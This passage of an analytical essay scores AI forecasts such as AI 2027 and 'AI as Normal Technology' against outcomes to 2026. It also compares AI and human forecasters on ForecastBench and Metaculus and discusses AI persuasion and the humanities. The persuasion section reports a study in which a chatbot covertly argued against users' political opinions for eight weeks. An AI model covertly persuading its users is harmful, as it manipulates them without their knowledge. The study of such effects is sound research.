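Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasts like this one treat new capabilities as if they were already changing society. They separate three stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns it into a product people can use, and diffusion spreads the product through society. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses the example of a code editor with AI built in. People first use it to make simple apps and only later change how they work to take full advantage of it.

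They expect each stage to have its own speed limit. Where mistakes are dangerous, people adopt new tools slowly, and for good reason. Prospect magazine cites their work on hospital systems that often failed in real use to predict conditions such as sepsis, and the unusual road situations that delayed self-driving cars. Organisations are also slow to reorganise. Factories needed about forty years to get large gains from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

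Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a drug trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years if a more capable AI designed the drug. They can therefore accept that AI will improve itself and still deny that society will change suddenly.

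Early use of chatbots fitted their view. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies.

The adoption argument is strong for hospitals and law firms but much weaker for AI research. OpenBrain can use its own AI to write code without persuading customers or waiting for a regulator, and real AI companies already use their own agents heavily. Inside a laboratory, the main obstacles are the need for judgement, experiments and computing power. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if an intelligence explosion happens inside a few companies.

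### The record to the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions twice, first in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and again in August. In October, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared many forecasts with what happened, with some overlap. The table draws mainly on these reviews. Its first entry concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

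| Forecast | Statement | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | About right |
| *AI 2027* | The leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) | Too slow |
| *AI 2027* | The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months among American companies in early 2026 | Wrong |
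| *AI 2027* | China begins to merge its AI research under state control in mid-2026 | No sign of it | Wrong |
| *AI 2027* | AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | METR's estimate for Anthropic implies more | Probably too slow |
| *AI 2027* | AI handles coding tasks of about three working weeks by the end of 2026 | Well short of this in September | Probably too fast |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Economic effects take decades, so little should show by 2026 | No large effect on total output or employment | Right so far |
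| *AI as Normal Technology* | High test scores don't mean that AI is useful in real work | Agents completed 2.5% of freelance projects in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026 | Right in 2025, less so now |

The statement about three-week tasks comes from the model behind the scenario and assumes 80% reliability. According to Todd, METR's measured horizon passed three hours in April, and the benchmarks that Naam extrapolated implied 26.7 hours by September. From either starting point, the horizon would have to double at least once every eight weeks to reach 120 hours by the end of the year.

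The AI Futures Project averaged the scenario's quantitative predictions and put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Its August update gave 70% to 90%, but not all of the rise reflects faster progress, because the update left out some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had come in lower than predicted. At 80% of the pace, everything in the scenario takes 25% longer, and superintelligence moves from December 2027 to about August 2028, which would be a small error for a forecast of this kind. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had found the scenario farfetched, wrote a year later that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality".

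The group predicted technology and revenue much better than politics. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had the same weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but Kokotajlo has conceded that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. These results are evidence against the strong form of Vinge's view, at least before superintelligence, since people foresaw a good deal about the technology. They also suggest that society's response is harder to predict than the technology itself.

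Nobody can yet score the claims on which the two forecasts differ most. All four milestones lie in 2027, and *AI 2027* warned that its story was much less grounded after 2026, when AI's own contribution to research begins to dominate. So far, people have mostly checked predictions that extend existing trends. Twenty months is also too short to confirm a forecast that spans decades, and both teams expected the economy of 2026 to look fairly ordinary. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and testing this requires direct contests between the two.

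### Paid work and jobs

The figures for freelance work come from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

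In 2025 the index was some of the best evidence of a wide gap between test scores and useful work. The gap has since narrowed faster than a decades-long transition would suggest, though the index leaves out jobs that require working with a team or talking to the client.

A success rate of 41% can change behaviour even though most attempts fail. Suppose an AI's attempt costs almost nothing and checking it costs 10% of a freelancer's fee. A client who tries the AI first and hires a person whenever it fails would pay, on average, 107.5% of the fee at the 2025 success rate, which is more than hiring a person straight away, and 69% at the 2026 rate. Adoption could therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly once AI becomes reliable enough to be worth checking. Clients who can't easily recognise bad work would still have reason to wait.

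Employment data show some effect on young workers but no general loss of jobs. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

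These results fit the scenario's prediction of turmoil among junior software engineers in late 2026, but they fit gradual adoption equally well. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published in a historian's newsletter, How to Think About Technology (2026), argues that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable." Still, Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% that most forecasters on one expert panel had expected.

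### How the authors of *AI 2027* changed their dates

The authors first moved their dates later, then earlier. After criticism of the model in May 2025, Lifland pushed back its median dates for a superhuman coder by about two years. That December they replaced it with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because they assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He meant an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

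METR's assessment caused the largest change. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

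Their reasoning starts from METR's estimates. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI multiplies progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Since software accounts for only about half of AI progress, this makes overall progress 1.45 times as fast. On these numbers, actual progress is ahead of the scenario, by five months according to the group's calculation.

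This relies heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 times the old one. At that pace, if AI again accounts for 80% of the increase, it multiplies progress by only about 1.2, and reality is behind the scenario. In the group's own model, a speed-up of 1.7 times by November had less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model was wrong, but they had not established why. They also supported the new date with several simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, though some also rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity.

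### How panels of forecasters did

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is one of the largest tests of expert opinion about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 80 experts to predict events up to the year 2100 and to try to persuade one another. In 2025 it checked the forecasts whose outcomes were known. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

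The participants expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. The institute also found no clear link between a person's accuracy on these short-range questions and their estimate of long-range risks such as extinction.

Todd found the same ranking in more recent forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin.

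| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
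| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Although Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most, he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He predicted that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which may turn out too high. He was right to expect no large effect on employment or total output yet.

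Other forecasts have also been too high. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. The largest underestimates have been in mathematics, where computers can check many of the answers and AI can practise on a huge scale.

### What repeated underestimation implies

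"Most experts think this is decades away" is now a weak argument against an early date. The researchers in the 2024 survey had published at leading conferences, but their median forecast was off by about 28 years on a question close to their own field. Doubts based on a mechanism, such as the time experiments take, depend less on the doubter's forecasting record.

But a run of low forecasts doesn't show that progress is accelerating. If a score rises by 15 points every year and forecasters always expect 10, their forecasts will always be too low, even though the pace never changes. Todd explains much of his own error this way. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. His forecasts became more accurate after he corrected this at the end of the year, along with a mistake about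 how benchmark scores rise.

A self-sustaining loop should keep surprising forecasters even after they have made such corrections. The closest example is the AI Futures Project's surprise in November, since its forecasters had been tracking the faster trend closely, but that surprise rests on a single estimate from METR. If the pace stays at about twice the old one through 2027, forecasters can adjust once and be roughly right from then on. The case for an explosion becomes much stronger if they adjust and their forecasts are again far too low.

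The record doesn't justify taking company leaders' dates literally either. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months takes six to eighteen months. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, 18 months after September 2026. By Todd's rule, counting from September 2026, it would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031.

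## AI systems against professional forecasters

Todd found that superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than AI experts have. AI systems now compete with superforecasters at predicting elections, wars and interest rates. Even if the AI systems become more accurate, that would not be enough to show that human predictions are irrelevant. It also matters whether anyone, human or machine, can predict rare or unprecedented events, and who decides which questions to ask and what to do about the answers.

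### How to score a probability

A single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was right, so researchers judge forecasters on many questions at once, usually with the Brier score. For each question, they take the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Someone who is always certain and right scores 0, someone who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

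The company Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares them with Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The table shows three of the races, all of which the Democrat won.

| Race | Superforecasters' probability of a Democratic win | Squared error | Polymarket's probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
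| Iowa | 52% | 0.230 | 43% | 0.325 |
| Ohio | 85% | 0.023 | 74% | 0.068 |
| Michigan | 84% | 0.026 | 75% | 0.063 |
| Brier score (average) | | 0.093 | | 0.152 |

These races make the superforecasters look better than they did overall. Across all 16 races the company scored, they led Polymarket only narrowly, with 0.086 to Polymarket's 0.101 (lower is better). Those scores count Alaska, which is still undecided, as a Democratic win. If the Republican kept Alaska, the superforecasters' score would rise to 0.108 and Polymarket's to 0.130. The superforecasters lead either way, but a single race can change a score by more than the gap between the two, so a reliable comparison needs far more than 16 questions.

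The Brier score has another useful property. Suppose that p is the best probability anyone could give from the available information, and a forecaster says q. The forecaster's expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second part comes from the forecaster's error and is zero when q equals p, so exaggerating doesn't improve the expected score. The first part remains even for a perfect forecaster, who should expect a score of 0.21 when p is 0.7.

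### ForecastBench in July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on long-range risks, also runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. At the time, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to need one or two.

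Cowen was closer. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

Half of the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a computer generates from published figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting and betting sites, many of which concern one-off events. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgement, because machines are well suited to looking up data and calculating how often things usually happen.

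The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, works in four stages:

1. It breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. It gathers recent material and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several language models each make a forecast.
4. Another language model examines their reasoning and settles on a final probability.

Cassi's system was the first from a named developer to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions, though it was slightly behind across both question types combined. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the overall scores on the benchmark's index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score): 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for ordinary people. Perfect foresight would score 100 and answering 50% every time would score 50, so superforecasters and the best AI are both still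 far from perfect.

The institute reported a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would put the superforecasters at least this far ahead 41% of the time. The result is no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't prove that the two are equal. The p-value was about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

The comparison uses forecasts from 39 superforecasters who answered a single set of questions in July 2024, while the AI systems answer new questions every round. The institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty but acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in October that it was still gathering the forecasts.

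### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the ForecastBench comparison. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters' predictions in ForecastBench are two years old, and the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and a randomised trial found that teams consistently beat individuals.

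Good Judgment also thinks the questions are too easy to answer from databases. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients instead ask about new geopolitical situations for which there is little data.

Superforecasters raised another objection. In a survey published in February, their median prediction was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many respondents doubted such a win would mean much. One respondent noted that if researchers test enough AI systems, a system will eventually pass by luck.

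The most serious criticism of the AI forecasts is that they copy the market. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market's price for each market question, which is roughly the crowd's probability, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and, by its own explanation, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, market prices implied a probability in the low 90s, and the AI's forecast dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improved the superforecasters' Brier score by only 0.0064. If the Fed had not cut, they would have received the worst possible score of 1.

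### What copying the market would score

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested the copying charge on 423,396 market-question forecasts. ForecastBench scores these questions by comparing each forecaster with the market:

1. On the 57 market questions resolved so far, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so they beat it by 0.0173.
2. ForecastBench subtracts that margin from the market's average score over all questions, 0.0769, which gives 0.0596.
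3. The index is 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6.

Dominus then worked out what a forecaster would score by simply repeating the price.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| Median superforecaster | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Copying prices can't by itself explain Cassi's rank. The prices are ten days old when forecasts are due, and even repeating the latest price would score only 72.3. The superforecasters also saw and used the prices, so the charge of copying applies to them too.

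However, the benchmark's own models were barely better than guesswork until they were given a crowd's estimate. This weakens the claim that human predictions are becoming irrelevant, since prices on these sites combine the predictions of many people (and, increasingly, of bots). The benchmark's models are much simpler than Cassi's system, which might do better than they did without the price.

Dominus tested 527 entries, and 442 scored significantly below the market. None demonstrably beat it after he corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus argues that these two can be judged without that correction because other people had singled them out before his analysis. This argument holds for the superforecasters but not for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it already ranked first on many of the same questions.

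The published index can also mislead people who follow it over time. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, though none of them had changed a forecast. The newer questions were harder for the market, which lowered everyone's index.

### The Metaculus contests

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids most of these problems by giving people and bots the same new questions. It chooses ten professionals for their records on the site and gives them three days for each question. They can see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots can't see the forecasts or the discussion. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, then compares their combined forecasts with those of the professionals.

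The score for each question is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 66%, the bots score −9.5. Zero means a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series. The third column converts each score back into a ratio of probabilities.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | Probability the bots gave to the actual outcome, relative to the professionals | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
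|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 82% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% | No |

If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The change since spring is also too small to distinguish from chance. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, though, the bots closed almost the whole gap.

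The best individual forecasters are still people. In a combined ranking for the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Bots probably do better as a team because combining their forecasts cancels some of their errors, but this has limits, as a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that a bot won the summer's Metaculus Cup, a larger public contest. It was the first AI to win one of these seasonal cups, and in July Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. But a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. The bot that came third in spring was in 40th place by the middle of the summer, and only two of the spring's top ten people were still in the top ten.

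Describing these contests as people against machines is also a little misleading, because top forecasters already use AI for research. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own studies and other work, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. If the professionals use similar tools, the contests compare what an experienced person adds to AI with what a bot maker's software adds, and by summer 2026 the two added about the same amount.

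### Speed and cost

AI may only need to match human accuracy to take over most routine forecasting, because it is faster and cheaper. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July, *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander described asking FutureSearch's AI whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes, and for $8, it gave a 7% probability and cited 212 sources. A second company's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. A team of human superforecasters might take weeks to answer such a question and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

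Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had written in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, changed his mind for a similar reason. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. To answer one question, an AI from Preseen, a company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He still thinks AI has worse judgement than people, but he now believes people often rely on judgement because they don't have time for a full analysis.

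### Is there a limit near the human level?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they believe that chance makes much of the error in such forecasts "irreducible" and that people are already close to the limit. If they are right, nearly all of a superforecaster's Brier score comes from p(1 − p), the part due to chance, so a better forecaster could lower the score very little.

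Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to come close to the human level at forecasting and stay there, so parity doesn't refute them. On the evidence of 2026, *AI is Not Normal Technology* is premature in listing their prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will falsify. Narayanan and Kapoor were also thinking particularly of teams of trained people with simple automated tools, which are harder to beat than the individual superforecasters on ForecastBench.

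The limit also depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who hasn't read the Ethiopian results might not be able to do better than 60%, while someone who has read them can be nearly certain. An AI that reads everything could therefore do better than the limit that applies to people in practice. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that no amount of intelligence helps with chaotic systems, where tiny unknown differences grow until they decide the outcome. That must be true at some range, but weather is chaotic, and meteorologists have kept extending how far ahead they can usefully forecast it.

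Scores alone can't show how close people are to the limit of forecasting accuracy. Suppose the best possible forecast on every question is 80%, and superforecasters say 70%. Their expected Brier score is 0.17 and a perfect forecaster's is 0.16, so removing every avoidable error would raise their score on ForecastBench's index only from 58.8 to 60. That difference would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, after about 250 unrelated questions, and the spring contest between bots and professionals had 99.

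A fair test would give several hundred new geopolitical questions to AI systems and to a team of trained people with simple tools, then repeat this as better models appear. If the AI's lead stays near zero while the models keep improving at other tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor are right. If it grows with each generation, people were not close to the limit. The last two Metaculus scores, −1.25 and −0.26, could be the start of a plateau or part of a steady rise that will soon pass zero. Alexander thinks another year should give a good idea of the answer and two years should settle it.

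### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests, so the study doesn't quite test the prediction.

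AI's persuasive effect may also depend on the setting. In an experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against its users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. People who agree to debate a machine give it their full attention, which it rarely gets in ordinary use.

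In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) concludes that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. He adds that researchers understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its mathematical ability. Persuasion also includes building relationships and changing what a whole society takes for granted, which experiments based on single conversations can't measure.

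### Rare and unprecedented events

The contests mostly test short-range forecasts of fairly ordinary events, because researchers can score a forecast only after the outcome is known. For half of ForecastBench's market questions, the market probability was already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

An average score is also a poor measure of how well someone predicts rare events. Suppose one country in a hundred has a revolution this year. Someone who answers 1% for every country gets a Brier score of 0.0099, and someone who rules out every revolution gets 0.0100. Both scores are close to 0, which is perfect, but neither set of forecasts helps a government decide which country to worry about. Prospect gives political revolutions as an example of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain bad at predicting. People aren't good at predicting revolutions either, so AI's failure would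 reflect a limit on prediction itself and would be no reason to prefer human forecasters.

Large crowds have a similar weakness. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved forecasts. The forecasts matched how often events happened fairly well overall, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

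AI progress has been especially hard to predict. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and it solved one in September. One such surprise proves little, but it fits a long pattern of forecasts that underestimated AI. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) expects AI progress to become harder to predict because it will increasingly depend on politics and culture.

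None of this supports Vinge's strong claim that people can know nothing about a world with superhuman minds. But good scores in forecasting contests held only in familiar conditions can't show that people or machines will forecast well after those conditions end.

### Alexander and the AI treaty

Alexander asked the AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 1%, and Preseen's gave 2.2%. People in his movement, which works to reduce AI risks, were putting much of their money and effort into such a treaty. He didn't accept the forecasts, because he thought the question was too different from those the systems had been shown to forecast well. He admitted that this was "a bad look", since he had worried in the same article that other people would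 be too stubborn to trust AI forecasts.

His doubt is reasonable, because there is no close precedent for such a treaty and AI experts have predicted AI better than superforecasters have. But anyone could use the same argument to dismiss an unwelcome forecast about something new. To be consistent, he would have to distrust a 60% forecast for the treaty just as much.

He could also have accepted the 1% and carried on. Suppose the campaign raises the chance of a treaty from 0.5% to 2%. The treaty remains very unlikely, but people who expect it to prevent a catastrophe could still think the extra 1.5 percentage points worth the money. They need to know how much their campaign changes the chance of a treaty, and they can't learn that from a single probability.

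AI forecasters have not yet been shown to do well on questions of that kind. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Causal questions are harder still, because two events can share a cause. For example, a failing economy might both help a candidate win an election and lead to a recession afterwards. To test AI on causal questions, the institute's researchers use the strategy game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with a real event such as a treaty.

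A forecast can also affect its own outcome. If donors read that a treaty has a 1% chance and stop giving, the treaty becomes less likely, and the low forecast will seem right. Harford worries about accurate forecasting systems that powerful companies control. He cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that the only way to be certain where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. He also thinks people lose something when a machine forecasts for them. Experts and officials who work through possible futures together learn what might change the outcome, and they may miss this if they only receive a number.

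## Humanities scholarship when AI can do the research

Harford worried that people who are given a forecast miss what they would have learned by working it out themselves. Scholars of history, literature and philosophy now face the same problem because AI can do their research. Two essays are about what might be left for them to do.

D. Graham Burnett, a historian of science at Princeton, argued in the *New Yorker* in April 2025 that AI will end factory-style scholarship but not the work of understanding, which he considers the real business of the humanities. *AI makes the humanities more important, but also a lot weirder*, an essay by another historian, quotes him calling it "madness" for universities to ban the tools and carry on as before. Burnett had asked his students to discuss the history of attention with a chatbot, edit the conversation down to four pages and hand it in. He wrote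 that reading the results was the most profound experience of his teaching career.

In *AI and the future of the humanities*, the critic Henry Oliver (2026) describes using AI to check a claim he had read and doubted, that the phrase "self-command" was not widely used in eighteenth-century moral writing outside the work of Adam Smith. Instead of going to the primary texts or looking for existing scholarship, he spent about 45 minutes questioning Claude and GPT-6 Astra, and came away "a little depressed" by how good they were. He expects less scholarship and more criticism in the long run, because finding out what people once said will rarely be worthwhile unless it serves some larger judgement.

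Oliver doesn't report the models' conclusions or whether he checked them against the texts, so his essay records an expert user's impression and doesn't measure accuracy. His question is also hard to settle, because showing that a phrase was rare requires searching nearly everything, and many sources exist only on paper. Oliver notes that keeping archives out of AI's training data would protect human work, but he rejects the idea because it would also keep the archives from "an ambitious teenager in Newcastle".

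### The argument for irrelevance

The case that human scholars will no longer matter has three premises:

1. The purpose of the humanities is to produce knowledge.
2. AI will produce that knowledge better than human scholars can.
3. People add nothing to a purpose that something else serves better.
4. So human scholars will add nothing.

People usually leave the third premise unstated, and it does not hold in general. The second-best historian of a period still finds documents that the best one missed. The premise is more plausible for AI, because a university that wanted to find more documents could run another copy of the better system. It therefore holds only if AI is cheap as well as good.

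Burnett rejects the first premise. Those who think interpretation needs a human standpoint reject the second. Others say that people must decide what AI is for, a task the argument leaves out. How much these critics have to prove depends on the strength of the evidence for the second premise.

### What the 91% measures

Microsoft's researchers ranked historians second among all occupations for overlap with what people use AI to do. A newspaper column, The Alpena News' *The humanities strike back* (2026), took this to mean that AI covers 91% of what historians do. The number comes from Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, and it means something much narrower. They calculated it as follows:

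1. A US government database breaks each occupation down into activities, such as researching historical or social issues. There are 332 in all.
2. A language model labelled about 100,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, from January to September 2024, with the activities involved.
3. An activity counts as covered if it makes up at least 0.05% of the total, the equivalent of about 50 conversations.
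4. An occupation's coverage is the share of its activities that pass this threshold, weighted by importance.

A teenager who asked Copilot about the causes of the First World War therefore counted toward the coverage of historians' work. A covered activity also counts in full, even if the AI can do only a little of it. The researchers chose the threshold to bring out differences between occupations, so an occupation's rank is more meaningful than its percentage.

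| Occupation | Coverage | Conversations in which the AI completed the task | Conversations in which it could handle at least a moderate share of the activity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 98% | 88% | 57% | 0.49 |
| Historians | 91% | 85% | 56% | 0.48 |
| Writers and authors | 85% | 84% | 60% | 0.45 |
| Mathematicians | 91% | 74% | 54% | 0.39 |
| Roofers | 2% | 94% | 38% | 0.01 |

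Mathematicians had the same coverage as historians and a lower overall score, yet two years later AI's most famous intellectual achievements were in mathematics. The questions people asked a chatbot in 2024 were therefore a poor guide to where AI would first reach the top of a field.

A language model also judged whether each task was complete. People who checked its judgements on other conversations agreed with it only weakly, though they agreed with one another about as weakly. Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement* says that it draws no conclusions about jobs disappearing. The database might list "writing reports" among a person's tasks, for example, but not the judgement needed to write them well.

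### AI against trained writers

Experiments on literary prose come closer to testing whether AI does better work than people. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing which were written by AI.

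When the models had only instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers thought the AI passages were better written. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of each of 30 authors, at a typical cost of $81 per author. After that, the trained writers chose the AI passage 74% of the time for faithfulness to the author's style and 58% of the time for quality. General readers chose it 80% of the time for style and 70% for quality.

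Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before the extra training and AI writing in 62% afterwards. This seems to be the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The results cover short imitations by models that are now old. The AI copied styles that people had invented, and so did the human writers it competed against. Nobody compared the AI's writing with Han Kang's own or asked the AI to invent a style.

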